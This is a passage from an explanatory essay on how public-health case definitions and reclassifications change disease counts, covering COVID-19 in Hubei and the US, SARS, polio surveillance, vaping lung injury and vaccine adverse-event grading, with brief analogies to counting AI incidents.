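The separate columns that WHO printed the next day were useful almost immediately. The National Health Commission reported in its *Feb 14* (2020) briefing that Hubei had removed 1,043 cases after verification, but did not say whether they were laboratory or clinical cases. In WHO's table, Hubei's laboratory total had risen by 1,728, exactly the number of new laboratory cases. Its clinical total had risen by only 2,052, despite 3,095 new clinical diagnoses. The difference is 1,043, so all the removed cases were clinical.

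When WHO merged the groups on 17 February, its total for China rose by 19,461 from the last laboratory-only figure of 51,174, which Bernews' *WHO* (2020) reproduced. Only 2,051 of the added cases were new that day. WHO explained the apparent increase in a note, but its table now had a single column for confirmed cases, so readers could no longer separate the groups by subtraction.

### Withdrawing the category

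Version 6 removed the clinical grade on 18 February because, Wang said, Hubei now had enough test kits. The grade had been part of the official count for only about a week (Fortune, 2020). WHO expected China to discard some of the earlier clinical diagnoses over the following days as patients tested negative.

Discarding a case after a negative test is ordinary reclassification, but Hubei subtracted discarded cases from new ones. It reported 349 new cases for 19 February, its lowest figure since 25 January, although Wuhan alone reported 615. According to China Daily, officials had counted 628 new cases, 615 in Wuhan and 13 in other cities, and then subtracted 279 older cases that had tested negative. The reported figure therefore gave neither the number of new cases that day nor the number discarded.

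Hubei reversed course on 21 February. Tu Yuanchao, a senior provincial health official, said some cities had deleted earlier cases because of version 6, and that nobody was allowed to deduct confirmed cases (Yang and Liu, 2020, *Hubei health authorities respond to data confusion*). The province raised its figure for 19 February from 349 to 775 (CGTN, 2020, *Hubei revises February 19 new confirmed coronavirus cases to 775*). Restoring the 279 removed cases would have raised it only to 628, so the other 147 must have come from further corrections. Malaysiakini's *Hubei province revises Feb 19 new cases tally to 775* reported that the province's party secretary had threatened to hold whoever removed the cases responsible.

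Banning deductions prevents unexplained falls in the total, but it also keeps people in the count who turned out not to have the disease. Publishing new cases and removed cases as separate numbers would have avoided both problems.

The count for 20 February also changed, from 411 to 631, because Hubei's prisons had reported 220 confirmed cases late. WHO's count of new cases in China rose from 399 in one report to 894 in the next. Both numbers would have misled anyone who read the increase as a sudden worsening of the epidemic.

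### Estimating the epidemic under one definition

Tsang, Wu and colleagues estimated what the case count would have been if one definition had applied throughout (*Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve*, *The Lancet Public Health*, 2020). They used laboratory-confirmed cases in mainland China from 2 December 2019 to 20 February 2020, arranged by the date symptoms began.

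The model assumed that infections grew at a constant exponential rate until the first lockdowns on 23 January, and changed at a different constant rate afterwards. Each broader definition multiplied the share of infections recorded as cases. If recorded cases jumped above a smooth curve around the time of a revision, the model attributed the jump to the revision.

However, the step would not fall exactly on the official date. Cases were reported an average of 8.6 days after symptoms began, so some people who fell ill under one version of the definition were classified under the next. Tsang and colleagues therefore let each revision take partial effect up to ten days before its official date.

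| Revision | Estimated increase in the share of infections recorded | 95% credible interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Version 1 to 2 | 7.1 times | 4.8–10.9 |
| Version 2 to 4 | 2.8 times | 1.9–4.2 |
| Version 4 to 5 | 4.2 times | 2.6–7.3 |

The estimates leave out version 3, which only changed how doctors graded severity, and versions 6 and 7, for which there was too little data. Multiplied together, the estimates imply that an infection was roughly 80 times as likely to become a recorded case under version 5 as under version 1. The estimate of 4.2 for version 5 does not measure the jump in reported cases on 12 February, because the data contained only laboratory-confirmed cases. Version 5 also widened the definition of a suspected case, so laboratories could confirm more infections.

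If version 5 had been in force from the start and enough tests had been available, China would have recorded about 232,000 cases by 20 February (credible interval 161,000 to 359,000) instead of 55,508. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre warned against using the study to suggest a cover-up. That seems right, because the estimate adds infections that an earlier definition would have excluded or that laboratories had no capacity to test, not cases that officials knew about and hid.

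### Why the doubling time changed

The number of recorded cases is the number of infections multiplied by the share that health workers record:

C(t) = p(t) × I(t)

Here p is the sensitivity of the surveillance. A constant p would leave the growth rate unchanged, but if p rises, its growth adds to the growth in infections, and the epidemic seems to spread faster than it does.

Suppose infections double every week, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. Health workers record 5% of them in the first two weeks, and a broader case definition raises this to 20% in the third. Recorded cases then go from 50 to 100 to 800. Infections have quadrupled in two weeks, but recorded cases have risen sixteenfold, so infections appear to double every three and a half days.

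Tsang and colleagues found an effect of about this size in the growth before 23 January. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69) divided by the daily growth rate.

| | Wuhan | Rest of Hubei | Rest of mainland China |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Daily growth rate, unadjusted | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Daily growth rate, adjusted | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Doubling time in days, unadjusted | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
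| Doubling time in days, adjusted | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The adjustment also lowered the estimate of how many people each patient infected at the start of the epidemic, from 2.8–3.5 to 1.8–2.0. If the editors of an AI incident registry accepted a wider range of events each year, its count could similarly grow faster than the number of incidents, even if every change were sensible.

The study's main weakness is that its simple model can't separate the effect of a broader definition from that of anything else that raised detection at about the same time. Laboratories were expanding their capacity during the same weeks, and Tsang and colleagues acknowledge that more testing can have a similar effect. They also assumed that each revision had the same effect everywhere, although version 5 set different rules for Hubei. The multipliers for individual versions are therefore less certain than the broader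 finding that rising detection made the epidemic seem to grow faster. That finding also depends on the assumption that infections grew at a steady rate before the lockdowns. Liang, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating effects of intervention measures on COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan*, instead built a model that accounted for improving diagnostic capabilities.

Other modellers dealt only with the February jump. *Control strategies against COVID-19 in China* notes that earlier models usually stopped before 13 February, and its own model has a special setting for Wuhan on that day. *Survival-Convolution Models for Predicting COVID-19 Cases and Assessing Effects of Mitigation Strategies* treats 12 and 13 February as outliers. These fixes handle the most visible break in the series but not the January revisions, which distorted estimates of early growth.

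### Probable cases in the United States

In the United States, the problem was instead that states did not all count the same grades. On 5 April 2020, CSTE approved an interim definition, which CDC's *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (2020) preserves. It included a probable grade, and CSTE recommended that CDC publish both confirmed and probable cases.

States adopted the recommendation at different times. The Miami Herald reported that 28 states and Washington, D.C. were still not reporting probable cases to CDC when the national total was about 1.9 million. Some of them may have been tracking these cases anyway, as Georgia was.

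On 14 August, CDC's *United States COVID-19 Cases and Deaths by State* (2020) showed 5,228,817 cases nationally. For California, Florida and Texas, which together had nearly a third of those cases, the columns for confirmed and probable cases both read "N/A". Readers could not tell from the table whether those states' totals included probable cases, so a difference between two states might partly reflect which grades each one counted.

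A state that began to report probable cases could also send months of them at once. CDC calculated each day's new cases by subtracting the previous day's running total from the current one, and did not usually revise earlier days unless a state asked. In December 2020, Texas reported 171,505 older probable cases. CDC's daily series shows no spike on the day of the report, which suggests CDC assigned the cases to earlier days.

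On 8 March 2021, Missouri reported 81,806 older probable cases and Texas another 1,295, and this time CDC counted them all as new. CDC's *Trends in Number of COVID-19 Cases and Deaths in the US* (2021) gives 124,338 new cases for that day, or 41,237 if the older cases are excluded. The seven-day average rose from 57,671 to 68,180. Without the older cases, it would have fallen to about 56,300.

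## SARS and polio: suspected cases that are ruled out

In February 2020, Hubei first subtracted ruled-out COVID-19 cases from its daily figures, then banned the removal of any case. Health officials had faced the same problem in 2003 with SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome), a new disease that killed 774 people. The United States removed ruled-out cases from its SARS total, which halved within two days. In the campaign to eradicate polio, countries instead keep ruled-out cases in a separate category and use the number of these cases to judge how well they are looking for the disease.

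### Counting SARS without a test

WHO issued a global alert on 12 March 2003, and CDC began national surveillance five days later, before the cause was known. *SARS Surveillance during Emergency Public Health Response, United States, March–July 2003* (Schrag, Brooks and colleagues, 2004) describes the first US case definition. A case was an illness of unknown cause with a fever above 38°C and respiratory signs such as a cough. In the ten days before falling ill, the patient must also have travelled somewhere SARS was spreading or had close contact with someone who might have had it.

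WHO graded a case as probable if an X-ray or autopsy showed pneumonia or respiratory distress syndrome, and as suspect otherwise. CDC adopted these grades on 29 April. The grades depended on how ill the patient was, whereas the anthrax grades depend on the kinds of evidence available. A traveller back from Hong Kong whose pneumonia had an ordinary but undetected cause could be a probable case, while a traveller with mild SARS was only a suspect one.

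CDC's *Updated Interim Surveillance Case Definition for Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome (SARS)* (2003) kept the two grades and added laboratory criteria, since laboratories had by then identified the virus and could test for antibodies to it. Each case now had both a grade and a test status. Patients take weeks to produce antibodies, so a negative result early in the illness did not rule out SARS. To rule it out, health departments needed blood taken more than 21 days after the illness began, a threshold CDC later raised to 28 days.

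At first, people stayed in the count even after a negative late test. On 21 May, CDC's *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* (2003) listed 355 US cases, of which six had tested positive and 116 had tested negative. About a third of the people counted therefore almost certainly had some other illness.

CDC did start excluding suspected cases that month if another diagnosis fully explained the illness. Such a diagnosis was weaker evidence against SARS than a late blood test. Schrag and colleagues found signs of another respiratory infection in 95 of the 201 patients whose samples CDC tested. Only two of the confirmed SARS patients had adequate samples for this testing, and one of them also had signs of influenza B, so finding flu in a patient did not rule out SARS.

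### The July revision

On 26 June, CSTE changed the definition so that a negative late blood test could exclude a case. CDC applied the change in mid-July, in its next update under the same title.

| | Suspect | Probable | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reported by 15 July | 344 | 74 | 418 |
| Excluded after a negative late blood test | 169 | 38 | 207 |
| Left in the count | 175 | 36 | 211 |
| Of those left, confirmed by a late blood test | 0 | 8 | 8 |
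| Of those left, no late blood sample | 175 | 28 | 203 |

The US SARS case count fell by half when CDC updated its case definition. CDC gave this reason in the title of its press release, *Update to SARS Case Definition Reduces US Cases by Half* (2003), and CIDRAP News gave it in the opening sentence of *CDC cuts US SARS case count in half* (2003). Anyone who followed the news that day could have understood why the count fell.

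A reader who later took the totals from the May and July bulletins, without the notes, would see a fall from 355 to 211 and might conclude that the epidemic had shrunk. The mistake would be easy to make, because SARS really was ending. WHO had announced on 5 July that all known person-to-person transmission had stopped. But these were cumulative totals, which count everyone who has been a case since surveillance began. The end of an epidemic can only stop such a total from growing. For it to fall, somebody has to take records out:

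change in total = cases added − cases removed

CDC published the number of negative tests in both bulletins, so readers can work out what each total would have been under the other rule.

| Rule | 21 May | 15 July | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| As published (negative tests excluded only in July) | 355 | 211 | −41% |
| Negative tests never excluded | 355 | 418 | +18% |
| Negative tests excluded on both dates | 239 | 211 | −12% |

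The same eight weeks can therefore show a steep fall, a rise or a small fall. Most of the published fall came from the definition change. The 12% fall in the last row came from ordinary reclassification, because 91 more people tested negative while the list grew by only 63. This assumes that none of the 116 people with negative tests in May had left the list for another reason. Confirmed cases rose from six to eight.

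The exclusions were probably sound. More than 95% of SARS patients develop detectable antibodies, so testing that found eight infections would be expected to miss fewer than one. The 203 people without a late sample are a bigger source of uncertainty. In the slightly smaller final dataset that Schrag and colleagues analysed, none of the 167 suspect patients with a definitive result had SARS, compared with eight of the 47 probable patients. If the 25 untested probable patients were infected at the same rate as those tested, about four of them also had SARS, though people who missed the test may have differed from those who took it.

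### What the ruled-out SARS cases were good for

Schrag and colleagues kept the negative cases in their analysis, which let them calculate the definition's positive predictive value. It was 4% among all cases with a definitive result and 17% among probable ones. CDC defended the loose definition as a means of early warning. That seems reasonable, because one SARS patient sometimes started a long chain of infections, as happened in Toronto and Singapore.

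Other ruled-out illnesses left far fewer records. CDC received 1,460 reports and counted 398 as cases. Staff took patients off the working list if they turned out not to meet the definition, for example after their travel history was clarified. State and local officials ruled out many more illnesses that they never reported to CDC. Grades also kept changing as new information came in, so state and national totals sometimes differed, which made the figures harder to explain to the public.

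Late in 2003, CSTE and CDC created separate classes for early warning and for counting. Under CDC's *Revised U.S. Surveillance Case Definition for Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome (SARS)* (2003), a patient with suggestive symptoms or exposure is classed as a "report under investigation", which health departments monitor in case they need to act. Only a patient with laboratory confirmation, or with more definite clinical signs and exposure, counts as a case of SARS in the national statistics. Officials would rule out most patients before counting them, so the published total should fall less often.

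### Taiwan and the missing evidence

The worldwide total fell too, from 8,427 in July to 8,096, and nearly all of that fall came from 325 cases that Taiwan discarded. Taiwan's count had already dropped before then. WHO's *Cumulative Number of Reported Probable Cases of SARS* (2003) listed 686 probable cases there on 25 June and 671 on 10 July, although the most recent case still dated from 19 June. A footnote to WHO's tables attributed such decreases to discarded cases. The 325 later discards left Taiwan with 346 cases in WHO's *Summary of probable SARS cases with onset of illness* (2015).

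Of Taiwan's 325 discarded cases, 135 had insufficient or incomplete laboratory information, and 101 of those patients had died. WHO does not explain in its summary what other evidence ruled them out. The same table lists 27 probable cases for the United States, which equals its eight confirmed cases plus the 19 probable ones that CDC was still investigating in December because late blood samples were missing. So the American total apparently includes people who had not been adequately tested, while Taiwan's leaves out at least some such people. The difference between the two totals partly reflects how officials handled missing evidence.

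### How polio surveillance works

Polio is hard to count because only about one in 200 infections with wild poliovirus in people without immunity causes paralysis, and because other conditions, such as the nerve disorder Guillain-Barré syndrome, can cause similar paralysis. When WHO and its partners founded the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI) in 1988, most countries counted polio cases from signs and symptoms alone, often once a year.

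Countries now look for every case of acute flaccid paralysis (AFP), whatever its cause. WHO's *Global guidance for conducting acute flaccid paralysis (AFP) surveillance* (2026) defines a case as a child under 15 with sudden floppy paralysis or muscle weakness, or a person of any age with a paralytic illness that a clinician suspects is polio. A case then goes through these steps:

1. A health worker or community volunteer reports the case within seven days of the start of paralysis. Clinics and hospitals also send regular reports, and must report a zero if they saw no cases.
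2. Within 48 hours of the report, a surveillance officer checks that the case meets the definition and examines the patient. The officer looks for any degree of weakness and does not need to diagnose its cause. Patients who fail the definition go on a separate list, with the reasons.
3. Staff collect two stool samples at least 24 hours apart, within 14 days of the start of paralysis, and keep them cold on the way to an accredited laboratory.
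4. The laboratory looks for wild poliovirus and for vaccine-derived strains, which descend from the weakened virus in oral vaccine and have mutated.
5. If the samples are late, damaged or missing, staff also test people who had contact with the patient. A doctor or surveillance officer examines the patient again 60 to 90 days after paralysis began, because polio usually leaves permanent weakness.
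6. Within 90 days, the case gets a final class. A national committee of volunteer paediatricians, neurologists, virologists and epidemiologists decides the cases that the laboratory could not settle.

| Final class | If the stool samples were adequate | If they were inadequate or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Poliovirus in a sample from the patient or a contact | The same |
| Discarded | No poliovirus | No poliovirus, and either no weakness at the later examination or enough other evidence against polio |
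| Compatible | Does not apply | No poliovirus, but weakness remains, or the patient died or could not be found, and the committee cannot rule out polio |

Each case's class is recorded in a field, so anyone can count the cases in each class. The *AFP Case Investigation Form* (2023) from PPHSN, a Pacific surveillance network, has one tick box for each of the three classes, just below the results of the later examination.

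### Why a compatible case is a failure

Unlike a "probable" anthrax case, which a later laboratory result may confirm, a "compatible" polio case is past the time when good evidence could be collected. Patients shed the most virus in the first two weeks of paralysis, and laboratories can detect it for six to eight weeks at most. After 60 days, staff no longer collect stool.

WHO therefore treats a compatible case as a surveillance failure. The family may have sought care late, the officer may have arrived late, or the samples may have got too warm in transit. Mapping these cases helps a country find the districts where surveillance is failing. Compatible cases may also be polio, so if two or more occur within four weeks in the same or neighbouring districts, WHO calls for a detailed investigation, including a search for unreported cases nearby.

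A committee could hide the problem by discarding every doubtful case. WHO calls this over-discarding and tells countries to check for it. The warning sign is a discarded case in which the stool samples were inadequate and the patient, at follow-up, still had weakness, had died or could not be found. Some of these discards are justified, since the committee may have good clinical evidence of another disease. A cluster of them needs investigating, and WHO suggests the committee may need retraining.

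The polio rules would have made the Taiwanese SARS figures easier to interpret. If a patient died before anyone collected adequate samples, experts would have discarded the case only if they had enough other evidence to rule out SARS. Otherwise, the case would have remained in the figures as a compatible case.

### Counting discards to measure the search

Guillain-Barré syndrome and other conditions cause sudden paralysis even where there is no polio. A country with good surveillance will therefore find such cases every year, test them and rule out polio. If it finds very few, it is probably missing paralysed children and could be missing polio too.

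WHO's target is for countries to detect at least one case of non-polio acute flaccid paralysis (AFP) a year per 100,000 children under 15. The target rises to two in countries at risk and in some whole regions, and to three where polio is endemic or causing an outbreak. Countries should also collect adequate stool samples from at least 80% of AFP cases. They need to meet both targets, because finding a paralysed child does little to detect polio if the samples are taken too late to show the virus.

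The two regions below are made up. Each has two million children and a target of two non-polio cases per 100,000 children a year, so each should find at least 40 a year.

| | North | South |
|---|---:|---:|
| AFP cases reported | 44 | 9 |
| Confirmed polio | 2 | 0 |
| Compatible | 1 | 3 |
| Discarded | 41 | 6 |
| Discarded cases per 100,000 children | 2.05 | 0.3 |
| Cases with adequate stool samples | 40 (91%) | 5 (56%) |

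South has fewer confirmed polio cases than North, but its count of zero is weak evidence that it has no polio. At least 40 children in South were probably paralysed from other causes, and it obtained adequate samples from only five patients, so a paralysed child there had at best about a one in eight chance of being found and properly tested. If two children in South had polio and were no easier to find than the others, the chance of missing both would be (7/8)², or about 77%. South's three compatible cases might also be polio. North's 41 discards are good evidence that it would have noticed many more cases if they had existed.

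Suppose South then trains its staff and reports 45 AFP cases the next year, one of them confirmed polio. Its polio count has risen from zero to one, but the number of discards shows that its search has also improved greatly. The rise alone is therefore no reason to think that polio has become more common there.

Many countries still miss these targets. *Surveillance To Track Progress Toward Polio Eradication* (Kishore, Krow-Lucal and colleagues), as quoted in Infection Control Today, found that 20 of 28 priority countries met the national AFP targets in 2022–2023, with substantial gaps remaining within countries. WHO's *Polio Transition Progress* (2026), which followed a different group of countries, found that the number meeting the target for non-polio AFP fell from 18 to 13 between December 2024 and June 2025. If the countries that stopped meeting the target reported fewer polio cases,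 that would be weak evidence that polio had declined there.

### Limits of the benchmark

A small district may report no cases in a year by chance, even with perfect surveillance. A district with 50,000 children and a target of two cases per 100,000 should expect one a year. If cases occur independently, the chance of having none is e⁻¹, or 37%. With 200,000 children, the expected number is four and the chance of none is 2%. WHO therefore defines a "silent" area as one that should have reported at least one case, given its population, but did not. In an outbreak, GPEI's *Strengthening Polio Surveillance during a Poliovirus Outbreak* (2026) recommends investigating silent districts first.

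A country could also meet its target on average, with cases from large city hospitals, and still miss an outbreak in a remote province. Polio is most likely to spread unnoticed among people whom health workers rarely reach, such as nomads or families in a conflict zone. The calculation for South may therefore well be too optimistic.

Staff who know the target can also adjust the numbers to meet it. WHO warns about data that look "too good to be true", such as stool samples collected on time from nearly every patient. Staff may be leaving out cases they found late, or changing the dates. A *checklist for acute flaccid paralysis case review* in the Pan African Medical Journal asks reviewers to check very high figures by visiting at least 20 known cases in each area that reports them.

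The target for endemic regions has also risen, from two per 100,000 on GPEI's *Surveillance Indicators* page to three in WHO's current guidance. An endemic country that finds 2.5 per 100,000 every year would meet the older target but miss the newer one, without any change in its surveillance.

The method depends on knowing roughly how much paralysis to expect without polio. Health officials had no such baseline for SARS because the United States had no national surveillance of pneumonia or similar illnesses, so nobody could say whether 1,460 reports was many or few. AI incidents are more like SARS, because their background rate of false alarms is unknown. Even if a registry kept its discarded records, its staff could not tell whether there were enough of them to show that they were searching well.

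## Vaping lung injury and vaccine reactions: grading a disputed cause

Polio surveillance works because laboratories can test for the virus, but no test could identify the lung illness that US states began to report in August 2019. All the patients had recently vaped, and nearly half needed intensive care. CDC named the illness EVALI, short for e-cigarette, or vaping, product use-associated lung injury. The patients were clearly ill, but the name included a cause that was still in doubt.

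### Defining an illness by ruling out others

The table below simplifies CDC's *2019 Lung Injury Surveillance Primary Case Definitions* (2019). Dabbing means inhaling vapour from substances such as cannabis concentrates.

| Criterion | Confirmed | Probable |
|---|---|---|
| Vaping or dabbing in the 90 days before symptoms | Required | Required |
| Abnormal patches in the lungs on an X-ray or CT scan | Required | Required |
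| Infection | A negative test for respiratory viruses, a negative flu test if flu was circulating locally, and negative results on any other infection tests the patient's condition called for | Tests found an infection, or doctors did not run the minimum tests; either way, the doctors believed infection was not the only cause |
| Another plausible diagnosis in the medical record, such as heart disease or cancer | None | None |

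The two grades differ only in their criteria for infection. Laboratories confirm anthrax by finding the bacterium or its toxin, whereas negative tests for infection helped to confirm EVALI. The weakness of this diagnosis of exclusion is that a pneumonia whose cause the tests miss looks just like EVALI. The case list also could not show by itself that vaping caused the illness, because it included only people who had vaped.

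The grade partly depended on how many tests doctors ran. Ghinai, Navon and colleagues (2020), in *Characteristics of Persons Who Report Using Only Nicotine-Containing Products*, studied 121 patients in Illinois. Of the 104 who reported vaping THC, the psychoactive compound in cannabis, 44% were confirmed cases. None of the nine patients with no sign of THC use was confirmed, mostly because they had not had the minimum infection tests. These nine were also older and more often women, so some may have had a different illness, though nine patients are too few to tell.

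Exclusion also works less well when other illnesses become more common. The figures below are for a made-up example in which tests miss 20% of ordinary pneumonias.

| | September | January |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real cases of vaping injury | 200 | 20 |
| Vapers with ordinary pneumonia | 100 | 300 |
| Pneumonias that the tests miss | 20 | 60 |
| Recorded cases | 220 | 80 |
| Positive predictive value | 91% | 25% |

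Real cases have fallen by 90%, but recorded cases have fallen by only 64%, and most of those left are false.

### Counting only hospital patients

In November 2019, Chatham-Stephens, Roguski and colleagues (2019), in *Characteristics of Hospitalized and Nonhospitalized Patients in a Nationwide Outbreak*, announced that CDC would stop collecting national data on patients treated outside hospital. These patients made up only 110 of the 2,016 whose hospital status CDC knew, and only 12% of the 110 were confirmed cases, compared with 55% of hospital patients. They resembled the hospital patients in age, sex and the products they used, so they were unlikely to add much to the investigation. Another reason for stopping was that finding them during the coming flu season would have taken a lot of work.

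From 3 December, CDC published only hospital cases and deaths, and it removed other patients from its earlier counts, according to its *Outbreak of Lung Injury Associated with the Use of E-Cigarette, or Vaping* (2020). This kept CDC's own series consistent but couldn't correct figures that other people had already copied. MDedge reported that the total was 2,172 on 13 November, before the change, and 2,291 on 3 December. If about 5% of the November total had been treated outside hospital, as in the earlier data, hospital cases rose by about twice the 119 that subtracting the two totals suggests.

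By 18 February 2020, states had reported 2,807 hospitalizations or deaths, including 68 deaths, to CDC, which stopped collecting the data that month. Krishnasamy, Hallowell and colleagues (2020) reported in *Characteristics of a Nationwide Outbreak* that 47% of cases were still only probable in mid-January. They acknowledged that the sensitive case definition had probably included some patients who did not have EVALI.

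Even so, the outbreak's rise and fall was almost certainly real. Krishnasamy and colleagues also tracked emergency department visits whose stated reason mentioned vaping, a measure that did not depend on the case definition. These visits peaked at 116 per million in the week of 8 September and fell to 35 per million by early January. Hospital admissions for EVALI peaked a week after the visits. News coverage may have made people more likely to mention vaping, but it would hardly explain the long decline that followed.

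### The lung fluid study

The strongest clue to the cause came from fluid that doctors had washed out of patients' lungs. Blount, Karwowski and colleagues (2019) tested samples from 51 patients in 16 states and from 99 healthy people. They found vitamin E acetate, an oily substance that sellers used to dilute THC products, in 48 of the 51 patients and in none of the healthy people. They found almost none of the other substances they tested for.

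All 25 confirmed patients had vitamin E acetate in their lungs, as did 23 of the 26 probable patients. One of the three without it later tested positive for a fungal lung infection, and doctors updated the diagnosis. These results are weak evidence that false positives were concentrated in the probable grade, because even if the grades meant nothing, all three negative results would have fallen there about one time in eight. The 23 positive results among probable patients are more useful, because they suggest that discarding that grade would have removed many real cases.

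None of the 99 healthy people in the comparison group reported vaping THC, and 90 of them gave their samples before 2019. The study therefore could not show whether people who vaped THC and stayed well also had vitamin E acetate in their lungs. Blount and Karwowski warned that vitamin E acetate might only be a marker for some other harmful substance.

Other evidence partly fills the gap. In Minnesota, none of the 10 products that police seized in 2018 contained vitamin E acetate, whereas all 20 THC products seized in September 2019 did. Later laboratory work described by Roswell Park, a cancer centre in New York State, found that inhaling the substance damages the lungs. Vitamin E acetate therefore very likely caused most of the outbreak. But CDC never ruled out other chemicals in some cases, and evidence about the outbreak as a whole does not show what injured a particular patient whose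 lung fluid nobody tested.

### Whether the event happened: the Brighton levels

When an illness begins soon after a vaccination, vaccine safety specialists often use one scale to judge whether the illness occurred and another to judge whether the vaccine caused it.

The first scale comes from the Brighton Collaboration, an international network of experts that writes case definitions for illnesses reported after vaccination. The table shows the scale's levels for myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood.

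| Level | Meaning | Evidence for myocarditis, simplified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Definitive | Inflammation in a sample of heart muscle, or raised troponin with an abnormal MRI or ultrasound scan of the heart |
| 2 | Probable | Symptoms such as chest pain, with at least one abnormal heart test |
| 3 | Possible | Symptoms with less specific signs, and no other diagnosis that explains them |
| 4 | Not enough evidence | Somebody reported myocarditis, but the record is too thin to meet the definition |
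| 5 | Not a case | The evidence shows that the patient did not have myocarditis |

None of these criteria concerns the vaccine, so an unvaccinated person could reach Level 1. *Disentangling a Thorny Issue*, a review of myocarditis and COVID-19 vaccines, applied the levels to reports from a US database for this reason. The levels could remove doubtful diagnoses but could not show what had caused the remaining cases.

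Other schemes grade the same uncertainty with different terms and thresholds. *Myocarditis and Pericarditis following COVID-19 Vaccination in Thailand* graded cases as suspected, probable or confirmed, using CDC criteria for the upper two grades. A patient with chest pain, raised troponin and an abnormal ultrasound, but no MRI or tissue sample, would be a probable case in Thailand and a Level 1 case under Brighton. Doctors rarely take heart tissue samples. *Myocarditis Post Moderna Vaccination* describes two studies of cases after another vaccine, with 54 and 136 patients, in which doctors took heart tissue from three people in total.

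### Whether the vaccine caused it: the WHO classes

The second scale is in WHO's *Causality assessment of an adverse event following immunization (AEFI)* (2019). WHO defines an adverse event as any unwanted medical event that follows a vaccination, whether or not the vaccine caused it. A committee then assigns the event a class.

| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A1 | Caused by the vaccine itself |
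| A2 | Caused by a defect in the quality of the vaccine |
| A3 | Caused by an error in storing, prescribing or giving the vaccine |
| A4 | Caused by anxiety or stress about the injection |
| B1 | Indeterminate: the timing fits, but there is too little evidence that the vaccine can cause this illness |
| B2 | Indeterminate: some evidence points towards the vaccine and some points away from it |
| C | Coincidental: something else caused the illness |
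| D | Unclassifiable, because information is missing |

The assessment has four steps:

1. The committee checks that the case is eligible, which includes having a valid diagnosis. A Brighton definition can supply one.
2. It works through a checklist. Is there strong evidence for another cause? Is this vaccine known to cause this illness, and did the illness begin within the period of increased risk? Is there strong evidence against a link?
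3. It follows a flow chart from the answers to a conclusion.
4. It records the class.

The second question on the checklist is about people in general, not the patient, so the first few patients with a previously unknown reaction will usually be classified as B1, however badly the vaccine harmed them. One patient's history rarely shows that a vaccine can cause an illness, but a growing number of B1 cases gives researchers a reason to find out. This approach is defensible only if somebody counts the B1 cases and follows them up; otherwise it could look like a way to clear a vaccine by default.

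The class a case receives also depends on who assesses it. In 2017, WHO had assessors in India and Zimbabwe test the method. It reported "realistic agreement" between them but gave no figure, so it is unclear how closely they agreed. WHO then clarified the checklist's wording.

### One patient on both scales

Suppose a 17-year-old has chest pain three days after a second dose of an mRNA COVID-19 vaccine. Troponin is high, and an MRI shows swelling in the heart muscle. This is a Level 1 case of myocarditis. These vaccines are known to cause myocarditis occasionally, mostly in young men and within days of the second dose, so the vaccine is a likely cause.

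But a blood test then suggests a recent infection with parvovirus B19, which can also inflame the heart. *Outbreak of paediatric myocarditis associated with parvovirus B19 infection in Italy* describes such cases among children in 2024. The myocarditis is as certain as before, but its cause is now in doubt.

The table shows how further evidence might change each grade. The WHO classes are the likeliest ones, and a real committee might disagree.

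| Evidence | Brighton level | WHO class |
|---|---|---|
| High troponin and abnormal MRI; no sign of infection | 1 | A1 |
| The same, with a blood test suggesting recent parvovirus infection | 1 | B2 |
| The same, with strong evidence of active parvovirus in the heart muscle | 1 | C |
| Chest pain and an abnormal heart tracing only; no sign of infection | 2 | A1 |

In the first three rows, only the cause changes. Between the first and last rows, only the certainty of the diagnosis changes. The two scales are not completely independent, because a committee can't sensibly ask what caused an illness that may not have occurred. The probability that the vaccine harmed the patient in this way is

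P(illness and caused by vaccine) = P(illness) × P(caused by vaccine, given the illness)

Suppose one patient has a 95% chance of having myocarditis and, if so, a 30% chance that the vaccine caused it. A second patient has a 30% chance of having myocarditis and, if so, a 95% chance that the vaccine caused it. The probability of vaccine-caused myocarditis is 28.5% for both, so a registry that stored only this figure would have identical entries for them. Yet doctors should look for other causes in the first patient and scan the second patient's heart to check the diagnosis. Someone counting cases of myocarditis from any cause should include the first patient and probably leave out the second.

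One grade therefore cannot express both doubts, and using the same words for both adds to the confusion. A "probable" case of EVALI had a definite lung abnormality but an uncertain cause, whereas a "probable" case of myocarditis in Thailand had an uncertain diagnosis, and its grade did not cover the cause. The same confusion could arise when an AI system is blamed for an injury.

### Why VAERS accepts reports without proof

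CDC and the Food and Drug Administration jointly run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which collects reports of illness after vaccination in the United States. Anyone can file a report, including patients, parents, doctors and manufacturers. The agencies accept reports without judging whether the vaccine caused the illness.

If VAERS required proof that a vaccine caused a reaction, it would miss the reactions that are most important to find. A doctor who sees one patient with an unexpected illness cannot prove that a vaccine caused it, and may never see another case. Only a national system that collects unproven reports can reveal similar cases elsewhere. WHO calls the result a signal, meaning information that makes a new link likely enough to be worth checking.

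This worked in 1999 with RotaShield, the first licensed vaccine against rotavirus, a gut infection. Jake Scott, a doctor, recounts the episode in CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, an opinion article. VAERS had received reports of 15 vaccinated infants with intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. As with the anthrax cases, officials acted before they could be sure. CDC said the evidence suggested a link but did not establish one, and recommended postponing further doses. Studies comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated infants then confirmed the risk, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine.

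### How people misread the counts

A count of VAERS reports can't be read as a rate of harm, because VAERS receives reports of only some of the illnesses that follow vaccination, and many of those reported have other causes. VAERS also doesn't record how many people were vaccinated, so it usually can't supply the denominator for a rate.

In 2021, opponents of COVID-19 vaccines nevertheless cited the number of deaths reported to VAERS as though the vaccines had caused them all. That number would have been large even if the vaccines were harmless, because many of the first people vaccinated were old or ill, and US rules required vaccination providers to report any death after vaccination, whatever its apparent cause.

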